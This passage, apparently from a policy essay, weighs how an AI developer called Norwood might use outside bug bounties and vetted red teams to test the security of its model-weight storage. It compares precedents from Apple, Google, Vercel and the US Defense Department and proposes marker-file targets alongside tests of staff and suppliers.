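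Norwood should also make the marker file as large as the model, or at least require testers to show that they could sustain a transfer of that size, because a few kilobytes could get past a cap on outgoing traffic that would stop terabytes of weights. A marker in storage doesn't test the protection of copies in the memory of serving machines, which would need their own marker.

### Vetted researchers on live systems

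If testers could reach the real weights, Norwood would have to be strict about who takes part. The US Defense Department, which has faced a similar choice, has run bug bounties since Hack the Pentagon in 2016, some of them for vetted researchers on systems closed to the public. By March 2024, outsiders had found more than 50,000 vulnerabilities in its systems, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. That total doesn't show how many were in sensitive systems.

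The department's experience suggests that an organization with important secrets can work with outside hackers, but it applies only partly to a private company. The department can use the government's security clearances, while an AI developer has to rely on commercial background checks. A flaw in one military system usually doesn't give an attacker full access to another, whereas a thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights.

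Google has gone further in opening a live system to outsiders. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company now offers $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control in its cloud. This is well over twice the maximum its Cloud rules offered in March 2025 for a production breach, and fifty times its initial reward for model theft.

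The offer still excludes the usual ways of breaking in. Participants must hack Google without other people's passwords (Antipov, 2026, *Взломайте Google без чужих паролей — получите $250 000*), so the reward is for flaws in the cloud's design, and phishing an administrator doesn't count.

Antipov's article is tagged "Borg", the system that runs Google's own services. If the reward covers Borg, it may also cover machines that train or serve Gemini. brutecat understood Borg to give each service its own identity. If so, an attacker who controlled one service could reach only what that service's identity is allowed to reach. Someone would have to test the real permissions to find out whether that includes the weights.

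Apple plans a middle course. In June 2026, it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, where it runs models it built with the technology behind Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises researchers access to live servers "in research mode" through the bounty and says details will follow later in the year. Apple had added nothing on the subject to its list of research posts by September 15.

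This could become the closest precedent for testing weight infrastructure, because the servers run a valuable model on rented hardware. But Apple hasn't made clear in the announcement whether the research servers will hold the production models. If they hold demonstration models, as the Mac version does, they will still be replicas, though more realistic than the Mac version.

### Public rules and private results

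A company can publish what testers may do and keep their findings to itself. OpenAI's private bounty for biological risks works roughly like this. For weight infrastructure, this arrangement would protect internal layouts, but it would lose much of the benefit claimed in the third premise, because a government gains little from the testers' independence if it can't learn whether they succeeded.

Once it had fixed the flaws, Norwood could publish the number of testers, the hours they spent, the methods they were allowed, and the markers they captured. Vercel promised to go further by crediting successful researchers and publishing a follow-up after the challenge. That openness is less risky for a sandbox company than for a company guarding weights.

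The table compares the precedents. The last column gives the main difference from a test of weight infrastructure.

| Precedent and date of terms | What outsiders can test | Top reward | Known result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute on a Mac, October 2024; rewards October 2026 | A replica with demonstration models | $1,000,000 | Not established | No real staff, keys or suppliers; protects user data |
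| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, June 2026 | Live servers in research mode, still to come | Not established | None yet | May not hold production models |
| Google kvmCTF, June 2024 | A contest computer | $250,000 | Januscape, if Kim's claim is right | Tests one boundary |
| Vercel Sandbox, August 2026 | Vercel's isolation of customers' code | $50,000 | A confirmed KVM flaw | No staff or stored secrets to target |
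| Google Root-in-Cloud, November 2026 | Google's cloud | $250,000 | Not established | Excludes stolen passwords; may not reach weights |
| US Defense Department, since 2016 | Public sites and some closed systems | Not established | More than 50,000 flaws in all | Has government clearances |

These precedents support a narrower proposal than opening the weight store to the public. Norwood could let anyone test a replica, which would expose software flaws at little risk, and let a small vetted team attack the live system with marker files as targets. An outside body would choose the team and publish the results. The objections about leaks and AI-written reports are much weaker against this plan than against an open bounty, though the vetted team would still pose some risk.

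The live test would also have to cover people and suppliers, or it would share the replica's main weakness. Norwood can allow the team to phish Norwood's staff, but it would need each supplier's consent to test that supplier, which it could ask for when a contract comes up for renewal. If a supplier refused, Norwood would at least know which part of the route nobody had tested.
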